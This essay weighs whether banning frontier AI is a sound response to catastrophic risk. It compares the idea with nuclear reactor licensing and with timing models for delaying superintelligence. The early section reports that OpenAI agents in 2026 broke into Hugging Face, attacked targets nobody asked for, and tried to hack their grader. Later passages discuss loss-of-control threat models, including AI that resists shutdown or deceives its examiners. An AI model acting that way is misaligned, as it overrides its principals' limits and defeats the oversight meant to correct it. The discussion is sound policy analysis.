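# Is a Ban on Frontier AI the Straightforward Answer to Catastrophic Risk? The Argument and the Comparison with Nuclear Reactors

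## What a ban would forbid, and which nuclear comparison is meant

A ban on frontier AI is a proposed national or international law that would forbid anyone to develop AI systems beyond some level of ability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. This work may lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and most proposed bans are aimed at preventing that. Supporters argue that superintelligence might cause a catastrophe and nobody can show that it will not, so society should refuse to build it, as it would refuse a nuclear reactor that nobody could show to be safe. Opponents answer that a ban would give up very large benefits and would bind only those who obeyed it. Several intermediate proposals would slow or supervise the work without forbidding it.

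### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Engineers use a program to set the weights rather than writing them by hand. They collect a huge amount of text, computer code and other data, and the program repeatedly makes the model predict pieces of that data, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever led to success.

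Much of the worry about safety starts from this procedure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that training produces hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, with no lines of code for a developer to debug when something goes wrong. Developers can test what a model does, but they cannot say with any certainty why it did it or how it would act in a situation unlike its training.

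Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips. Sixteen H100s, a common type, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training runs are usually measured by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues' figures.

Research is the other main input. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, some people work on theory, others turn it into code, systems engineers scale up small experiments, and further teams find or generate data and check the finished model for harm. Their work yields algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. AI now does a good part of this work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that the company published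 in May 2026. A model that could do all of these jobs could build a better successor, which could then do the same, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Anyone who wants to stop frontier AI therefore has to restrict both hardware and research, and hardware is much easier to see and count.

### What could go wrong

Supporters of a ban worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard this as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and human extinction as its likely end. It could happen without any malicious person if a capable system's goals differ from those its developers intended. A small case, with minimal economic damage, occurred in the summer of 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks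 on their own) broke into another technology company, Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, says in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved no better could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

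Engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks can also result from misuse, in which the model obeys a user who intends harm. A model with expert knowledge of biology might help a small group make a pathogen that the group could not have made alone. Barnett and Scher add that biological weapons appear much easier to build than to defend against. AI could also lead to catastrophe less directly, through war between great powers. If AI threatened to neutralise one power's nuclear deterrent, that power would have a reason to strike first, while it still could. Barnett and Scher also list the lasting entrenchment of an authoritarian regime among the risks.

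These outcomes differ enormously in size. They range from the threshold in a draft American bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarises, to human extinction. The bill counts as catastrophic a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The outcomes also become possible at different levels of AI capability. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks, as Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts, and Mythos was not a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would therefore mainly address loss of control and leave much of the danger from criminals and terrorists using lesser models in place.

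### Ban, pause, licensing, pacing

Public debate runs four policies together. What separates them most clearly is what happens if nobody takes any further step.

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing a class of AI, either with no end date or with conditions for lifting it. It stays in force unless someone acts to lift it. One example is the bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, which would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the campaigner Miotti calls the bill the world's first of its kind.

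A pause, or moratorium, is a halt meant to be temporary. If it has a fixed term, work resumes by default when the term ends, unlike under a ban. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported the best-known case, an open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

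Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity until a regulator has approved the applicant's evidence of safety, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that oversees American nuclear plants. The Frontier Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would license the auditors who inspect AI companies, but not the models. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The burden of proof would then fall on the government, which would have to show that the company's actions were dangerous.

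Pacing means slowing AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's words, it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". People who support pacing may have in mind anything from a two-week delay to one of most of a year. Anthropic's own first step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

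In practice, these policies overlap. The AI Futures Project treats a temporary pause as the first of its options for pacing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would prohibit superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency was running, and give that agency a process for reviewing models, which is close to licensing. In an open letter on pacing in July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the American government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed" to slow automated AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

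### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most widely signed call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

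Conditions of this kind are exit conditions, which the world has to meet before a halt ends. The scientific condition requires both safety and controllability. A superintelligence that behaved well might be safe, but it would still fail if nobody could correct it or switch it off. "Broad" allows for some dissent, though the text does not specify who would poll the scientists or what evidence ought to persuade them. The paragraph before the sentence helps explain the condition about the public. It lists harms that could happen without any accident, including economic obsolescence and the loss of liberty and dignity. A perfectly controllable superintelligence could still put most people out of work, and engineers have no special authority to accept that on everyone's behalf. The text leaves open whether the public of one country or of the whole world has to agree. The words "not lifted before"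 set only a minimum, so meeting both conditions would permit an end to the prohibition without requiring one.

Signatories disagree about what to call the Statement's proposal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, says in the organisers' announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. By the definitions above, it is a ban with exit conditions. Still, Russell has a point, because the Statement shares an important feature with licensing in that it places the burden of proof on those who want to build. It lacks the rest of a licensing system, which would include an applicant, a regulator and a written standard. It also calls for a single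 decision about a whole technology, whereas a regulator would license one machine at a time.

The sentence forbids only the development of superintelligence. Its organisers say they welcome controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same position on a wider ban on advanced AI research. Under that ban, ChatGPT and self-driving cars could stay, and medical AI could be exempt if it had proper oversight and avoided "dangerous generality".

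A law would probably have to forbid more than the Statement does. Nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a superintelligence, so legislators would have to set the limit using something inspectors can observe beforehand. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, while allowing continued use of existing models. A ban's scope would also depend on how it defines the AI it covers. The Statement's context paragraph refers to AI that can outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already do so. An enforceable ban would therefore stop much more than what its supporters want to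 prevent, including the next ordinary version of today's products.

### Reactor, bomb and treaty

Nuclear technology comes up on every side of this debate, and the people who invoke it have at least three different things in mind.

A reactor is a useful machine that can fail very badly, and its owner may not run it without a licence. Altman's suggestion fits this comparison, as does the observation on the book's companion site that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. (The same site holds that American regulators went much too far and nearly destroyed their nuclear industry. It uses the case to show that societies can stop a technology, without claiming that they chose well.) The reactor comparison helps with questions about who must prove what, to whom and with what kind of evidence, before a dangerous machine may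 operate. It can also help show what a society loses when it refuses one. It is of little use for questions about rivals, because a country that refuses a reactor avoids the danger from that reactor, but a country that refuses a superintelligence is not protected if a foreign company builds one.

The bomb is a better guide to rivalry than the reactor, because states raced to build it for fear that others would have it first. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that superintelligence is a threat on the scale of nuclear war. He adds that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown, and he expects a superintelligence to be capable of all three. Klyman and Piliero point to another difference, that states built the bomb but companies build AI: in 2023 firms produced 51 notable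 machine-learning models and governments produced two. The bomb can help to explain why competitors find it hard to stop, but it offers no safety standard for developers to meet, because a bomb that works as designed still causes a catastrophe.

The third comparison is with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, though a few states outside it have built bombs. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had the inspectors in mind when he proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This comparison concerns verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. It partly holds, because advanced chips, like the equipment for enriching uranium, are physical, finite and held by few. But nuclear inspectors have a fairly clear line to watch. A power station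 can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, as Klyman and Piliero explain, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A finished model is also a file, so anyone who has it can copy it.

The comparison with reactors matters most to the case for a ban, because that case starts from the argument that nobody should build more frontier AI when it hasn't been shown to be safe. The comparisons with the bomb and the treaty become relevant once someone has to enforce the ban across borders.

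Browne calls prohibition the "common-sense response". The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the same case by describing a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, whose driver should stop but proposes only to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He is objecting both that no one could bring about a stop and that stopping is the wrong response to the danger. Häggström's analogy doesn't address the first objection, because the car has one driver and a working brake, and frontier AI has neither. The question therefore has two parts, which may have different answers. The first is whether a ban is a direct remedy for the risk of catastrophe, meaning that it acts on the source of the danger. The second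 is whether it is a simple one, meaning that governments could adopt it and keep it in force without first solving other hard problems.

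## The argument from a severe but uncertain danger to a halt

A ban can be a direct remedy only if the danger gives a good reason to stop. Supporters rarely write that reasoning out in full, but it needs five premises:

1. If superintelligence went wrong, the harm would be vast and nobody could undo it.
2. The probability of its going wrong is not negligible.
3. Nobody can now show that the probability is small.
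4. Stopping development would remove the cause of the danger.
5. Waiting would cost less than the risk it removed.

If all five premises hold, developers should stop, at least until someone can show that the danger is small. An opponent needs to refute only one premise, and the main critics reject different ones. Few deny that the harm could be vast, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not necessarily kill everyone. His main objection is to the claim that waiting would do little harm. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, thinks AI is about as dangerous as other sciences, or somewhat more so, and so rejects the premise about probability. Amodei, who calls a stop infeasible, rejects the premise that stopping would remove the cause.

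The premise that nobody can show the danger to be small has the widest support. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes experts as divided over how hard a superintelligence would be to control, and they could hardly be so divided if anyone had convincingly shown that one would be safe.

### Aguirre's fusion plants

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, turned the argument into a thought experiment in *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, a 2023 article in The Hill. Aguirre imagines that companies have made a breakthrough in nuclear fusion and are racing to build power plants. The prototypes work and could supply almost unlimited clean energy, but nobody can show that they are safe. Thousands of scientists warn that the plants might leak or explode, and that larger versions might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Experts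 try to rule this out and fail. Some reactors are already leaking. The companies admit that they cannot guarantee safety but keep building bigger plants, and one intends to sell a do-it-yourself kit. Aguirre asks readers what they would want their elected leaders to do.

The thought experiment is best at showing that most people would want construction to stop without first asking for a probability. For them, it is enough that competent people have looked for a demonstration of safety and not found one. The thought experiment is less helpful on the remedy, because it makes stopping look easy. In it, all the companies seem to answer to the same leaders, although a plant that could ignite the atmosphere would be just as dangerous in a foreign country. Society can also keep using its existing power stations, whose harms, such as deaths from coal smoke, it already tolerates.

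Aguirre does address what would be lost by waiting for AI. He argues that the general-purpose models of 2023, together with specialised systems, could deliver the promised gains in health and science without anyone building something superhuman. His demands are also milder than the story suggests, and close to licensing. He wanted a federal register of giant AI experiments, safety features in the chips, a government able to trigger a pause, and a rule that developers must demonstrate safety before deployment, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. The fear of an unproven machine is a reason to put the burden of proof on its builder. To justify a halt, a supporter also has to show that stopping would work and that the benefits would outweigh the losses.

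### The bomb that might have ignited the air

In 1942, about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley to work on the atomic bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat might make pairs of nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy from that might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, in a reaction that nothing would stop. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the fear seriously enough to go and warn his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe did the calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

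Teller later studied the problem in more detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a report called LA-602. A fire of this kind spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses, mainly as radiation. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even when they assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to believe. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than those being considered could produce those temperatures, according to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

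This report probably recorded a conclusion the physicists had already reached. Inside Science dates it to 1946, after the first bomb test in July 1945, and Bethe maintained that the physicists had settled the question well before the test. Popular accounts sometimes suggest instead that the report cleared the test.

Compton's famous threshold is less well supported. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) repeats the usual story that Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of destroying the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. The number is also uncertain, since Horgan gives it as one in three million,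 which is nine times smaller. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, but infers that Compton probably did say it, because he could easily have disowned it. The threshold is therefore weak evidence of any safety standard the wartime project applied.

Buck also reported that Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If he meant it, he would have given up the race for the bomb had the calculated risk been too high. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this with a future AI race, in which officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

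Compton was less careful about other people's safety when he approved the world's first reactor, under the stands of a football field in Chicago, without telling the president of the university that owned the field. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes his later explanation that the president, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no.

### What the physicists had

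The episode gives AI developers less support than it first seems to. The scientists feared the end of the world and were right to carry on, but they did so because their calculations had answered the question roughly three years before anyone could test a bomb.

Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why the answer deserved trust. The theory of how light nuclei react had passed every experimental test at low energies, and applying it to heated air meant extending it to energies lower than those physicists normally used in the laboratory. Bethe warned that extending it to higher energies would call for great caution, because new phenomena would certainly appear there.

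Stars provided further evidence. The air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, and the centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times hotter. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, yet even there the carbon would take millions of years to burn, at least 10¹⁴ times longer than an explosion. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of their temperature depended partly on theory. The margins were so large that the physicists could make pessimistic assumptions wherever they were ignorant and still conclude that the bomb was safe in this respect.

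AI developers have no comparable theory, and the systems that worry people most will be more capable than any that exist, so developers have to extrapolate from weaker ones. They also have no natural evidence comparable to the stars, since there are no known superintelligences that have run harmlessly for long periods. The physicists were asking about a single mechanism, while an AI system might cause a catastrophe in many ways, including some that nobody has identified.

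Even for bombs, Bethe wrote that another detailed study would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved design. An AI company that followed this example would need to demonstrate safety again for each more capable model.

The comparison also helps answer the complaint that the argument would ban anything. If showing that a danger is small meant proving that it is zero, no new technology could pass, because someone can always imagine a disaster that nobody can rule out with certainty. The physicists who did the bomb calculation met a more reasonable standard. They examined a specific mechanism, made pessimistic assumptions and still found a large margin. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that LA-602 allowed for a distant possibility that the fire might spread in some more complicated way. Physicists met a similar standard for particle colliders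 by showing that one feared catastrophe was much less likely to start in a collider than to have happened naturally already. So the argument applies only to technologies for which experts take a route to disaster seriously and nobody can produce evidence of this kind, and frontier AI is at present one of them.

### Guessed probabilities and normal technologies

AI researchers have only personal estimates of the risk. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) collected several. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, has said 10% to 20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. None of these figures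 comes from accident records or a tested model. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Critics object that nobody should make policy from invented numbers. They are right that multiplying 10% by the world's population would give a guess a precision it doesn't have. But the argument for a halt needs only the claim that the risk is more than negligible and that nobody can show otherwise. Someone with no grounds for saying 10% has no better grounds for saying one in a million. The objection has more force against the claim that the losses from waiting are smaller than the risk it removes, because nobody can compare the two without some idea of how large the risk is.

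Gyges objects on different grounds, arguing that AI is roughly a normal science and that society should manage it as it manages physics and biology, with research into how models work, safety tests and criteria for release. Gyges offers several reasons for calm. Language models have turned out to be fairly good at understanding what people want. Training them takes too much electricity and hardware for a system to improve itself without limit in someone's basement, which earlier writers feared. Only about five companies do the work that needs watching. Gyges also cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who sees a good chance that ordinary research will solve alignment for today's kind of model within ten years.

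These are reasonable grounds for doubting that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, the claim Gyges sets out to refute, but they are much weaker grounds for dismissing a risk of 5% or 10%. Some of them even support the case for a halt. If only five companies can build frontier models, a government could stop them more easily, and if ten years of ordinary research might solve the problem, waiting ten years would be worth a good deal. Gyges also concedes that much more efficient algorithms would weaken the point about electricity.

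The most important question in this dispute is whether people could recover from the first serious failure. Societies made aircraft and medicines safe largely by trial and error. When something went wrong, investigators found out why and regulators changed the rules. If AI failures are similarly limited, a ban would be an overreaction, because people could learn from each accident how to prevent the next. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was a failure of this sort. But by definition, nobody could correct a loss of control to a superintelligence. The normal-technology view is therefore strongest for today's AI and weakest for the systems that most proposed bans are meant to prevent.

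### When waiting pays

A calculation with illustrative figures shows what determines how much is lost by waiting. Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of losing everything, that each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, and that each year of delay reduces the value of a good future by 1%.

The first year of waiting brings the risk down from 10% to 8%, a gain of 2 percentage points at a cost of about 1. The second year gains 1.6 points, the third about 1.3 and the fourth slightly more than 1. A fifth year would gain only 0.8 and still cost about 1. Waiting therefore pays for four years, and by then the risk is about 4%. Different assumptions give very different answers:

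| Starting risk | Yearly cut in remaining risk | Yearly cost of delay | Full years worth waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | a fifth | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | a half | 1% | 3 |
| 10% | a twentieth | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | none | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | a fifth | 1% | 11 |
| 10% | a fifth | 2.5% | 0 |
| 10% | a fifth | 0.0001% | 45 |

Faster learning can shorten the best wait because the work is finished sooner. If learning is very slow or absent, a temporary pause has no benefit, and the only sensible choices are to build at once or never to build. Never building is then better only if a world without superintelligence is worth more than 90% as much as a world in which superintelligence goes well. Someone who likes the present world and distrusts grand promises may well believe this, but not someone who expects superintelligence to end disease.

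In this calculation, a halt therefore has value only if people use the time for safety research. A law that also stopped that research, or scattered the researchers, would leave the risk unchanged.

How much is lost with each year of delay depends mostly on whose interests count. If humanity could have a million good years ahead, a one-year delay gives up a millionth of the total, and the bottom row of the table applies. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that on such a view even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. People who are alive now and may die during the delay stand to lose far more. Delay also leaves everyone exposed to other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a safe superintelligence could reduce the threat from synthetic biology and other new technologies, so delay lowers the total risk of extinction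 only if AI's share of that risk is large enough. An earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found, to its author's surprise, that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Some people will reject the method whatever the figures. By this calculation, going ahead at a 4% risk is better than waiting another year, because the delay would lose more than it saved. The calculation leaves out whether anyone has the right to impose a 4% chance of extinction on everybody else.

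### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Bostrom's paper is the fullest attempt to show that delaying superintelligence does serious harm. He leaves out future generations and considers what would give people now alive the longest and best lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as its opponents often do. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will, just as 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

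Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would abolish ageing, giving everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

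A second model allows for waiting while safety improves. The best length of wait, *t*, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400). If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Otherwise people should wait until the lives saved by a slightly safer launch no longer outnumber the lives lost in the meantime. Some of Bostrom's results are:

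| Yearly cut in remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom stresses that most of these delays are short. But under some people's assumptions, the model does not support the present race. For someone as pessimistic as Barnett and Scher who expected slow but steady progress on safety, the best delay in the model would be more than a decade. Under most assumptions, the model counts against a permanent ban.

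The results also shift with modest changes in the assumptions. At a 50% risk with no progress on safety, the recommendation changes from launching at once to never launching if people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the recommendation changes back to launching at once.

Bostrom's formula uses a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, which overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The current rate is about 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year in a world population of about 8 billion. (The average person has 40 years left because most deaths will come later, as today's population ages.) For the earlier example, a 10% risk that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives an optimal wait of about five weeks with a death rate of 2.5%, but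 about five years with a rate of 0.8%. So even if only living people count, the case for haste is weaker than Bostrom suggests.

### Who is the patient?

Critics have mostly attacked what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that it ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that it reflects what people want for themselves, since he thinks few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. And Bostrom's surgery, unlike real surgery, goes ahead without the patient's consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He does not require unanimity, which would amount to a permanent ban.

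In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly argued that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Other commenters argued that a superintelligence that was badly aligned, or that served a few powerful people, might leave everyone else in a condition worse than death, an outcome the model doesn't include. Another commenter asked why the model gives so little attention to the chance that ordinary medical research will extend lives without superintelligence.

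Bostrom answered that the interests of living people are only one part of ethics, and that he was working out what follows from that part. He added that governments in practice care far more about their present citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. He largely agreed about medicine, saying that progress against ageing would make a longer wait reasonable. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it leaves a large gap in the paper as a guide to policy. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and a model that leaves them out will tend to favour haste.

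These replies don't fully answer the point about lives lost to delay. If superintelligence would bring cures decades earlier, a ban would lead to the deaths of people those cures could have saved, most of whom are old, ill or poor. Bostrom notes that such people have the most to gain from an early launch and are the least able to wait. Aguirre answers that existing and specialised AI can deliver much of the same medicine. To the extent that it does, fewer people would die from the delay, but some still would unless those systems could do everything a superintelligence could.

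### Studying the danger without building it

Bostrom also argues against stopping early because safety researchers could learn more once a dangerously capable system exists. Today they have to work on weaker models and guess which findings will carry over. With the system available, they could examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower gains for perhaps a year. He concludes, under the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that a pause would do the most good after developers have built the system and before they put it to wide use.

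It seems researchers could still learn something during an early halt without building the next system. They do not fully understand the models they already have, and the proposed bans would generally leave those models available for study. Bostrom himself assumes moderate progress before the dangerous system arrives. His plan for a late pause also relies on keeping that system contained while researchers examine it, and on companies or governments being willing to stop when the rewards are closest. If the system could escape or deceive its examiners, the pause would begin after the most dangerous step.

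The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. At some stage there may not be enough time to make sure that the next generation will not destroy humanity. Opponents of restraint can deny that this could realistically happen, but Carlsmith argues that those who admit it could and still reject restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases.

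The challenge works well against people who accept the danger but reject every kind of halt. Bostrom can answer that he recommends a pause at the critical stage. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a partial answer, for the cases in which 90 days is enough. Gyges can reply that the cases are too unlikely to plan around, but would then need evidence for that.

Carlsmith's argument most strongly supports creating the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", so that governments could act if the evidence became more alarming. Aguirre likewise complained in 2023 that "the brake pedal does not even exist". Carlsmith's argument does not show that development should stop today, but he thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold back a good deal as it approached very powerful systems, even if that delayed their benefits.

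His doubts concern real governments. An international halt could concentrate power in whoever ran it or give authoritarian states an advantage, and limits on computing hardware would become less effective as algorithms improved. Bostrom adds that a halt might push work into secret or military projects, or unintentionally become permanent. Better chips and methods might also accumulate during the halt, making progress sudden and more dangerous when it ended.

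Supporters can fairly reply that several of these describe a failed halt, and that a successful one would prevent them. But the premise that stopping removes the cause is true only if the halt succeeds. A government can attempt a halt but can't guarantee its success, and an attempt that left foreign or secret projects running would give up many of the benefits of AI while keeping much of the danger.

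## How a nuclear reactor is shown to be safe enough to run

A reactor's owner has to show that the danger is small before running the reactor, which nobody can yet do for superintelligence. The bomb physicists could settle their question by examining a single mechanism, but a reactor can fail in thousands of ways. Owners and regulators therefore rely on a long legal procedure and, since the 1970s, a method for calculating how often accidents can be expected to happen.

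### From application to licence

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it illegal to build or run a commercial reactor without federal permission, which now comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Traditionally, a company needs a construction permit first and an operating licence later. It can instead apply for a combined licence that covers both, as POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains.

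The company first submits details of its site and design, along with a safety analysis. The analysis uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the plant's safety systems would keep the fuel cool in a set of severe accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The company must also build several barriers between the fuel and the public, so that no single failure releases much radioactivity. In most plants these are the metal tubes around the fuel, a thick steel vessel and a sealed containment building.

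NRC engineers check the analysis, send the company questions and may run calculations of their own. A committee of outside experts advises the NRC, and opponents can contest the application at a hearing. The NRC must then decide whether it has "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for the public. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), explains that this means avoiding undue risk rather than all risk.

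Inspectors watch the construction and then work permanently at the running plant. After an incident, the NRC estimates how close the plant came to a serious accident, and it generally sends a larger team to investigate when the plant came closer. The NRC can also suspend or revoke a licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

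### Calculating how often an accident should happen

A probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to calculate how often the plant will suffer serious accidents. The usual result is the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that badly damage the nuclear fuel.

Engineers start with an initiating event, something that disturbs normal operation. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. The plant has two diesel generators for this. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the fuel for some hours, until the batteries that control it run out.

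An event tree traces what could happen next. It splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and another where it fails, and engineers follow every branch to a safe shutdown or to core damage. To find the probability of a particular failure, they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes.

In this example the fault tree for "no generator works" has two causes. Each generator might fail by itself, with a probability of 1 in 50, so both do so by coincidence 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time. A single cause, such as dirty fuel or a flood, might also disable both, with a probability of 0.001. The total is 0.0014. Suppose also that the steam pump fails 5% of the time, and that when it works, the crew still fails 10% of the time to restore power before the batteries run out. Two branches then end in core damage:

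| What happens after outside power fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| No generator works and the steam pump fails | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.05 | 3.5 in a million |
| No generator works, the pump runs, but power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 6.7 in a million |
| Both branches together | | about 1 in 100,000 |

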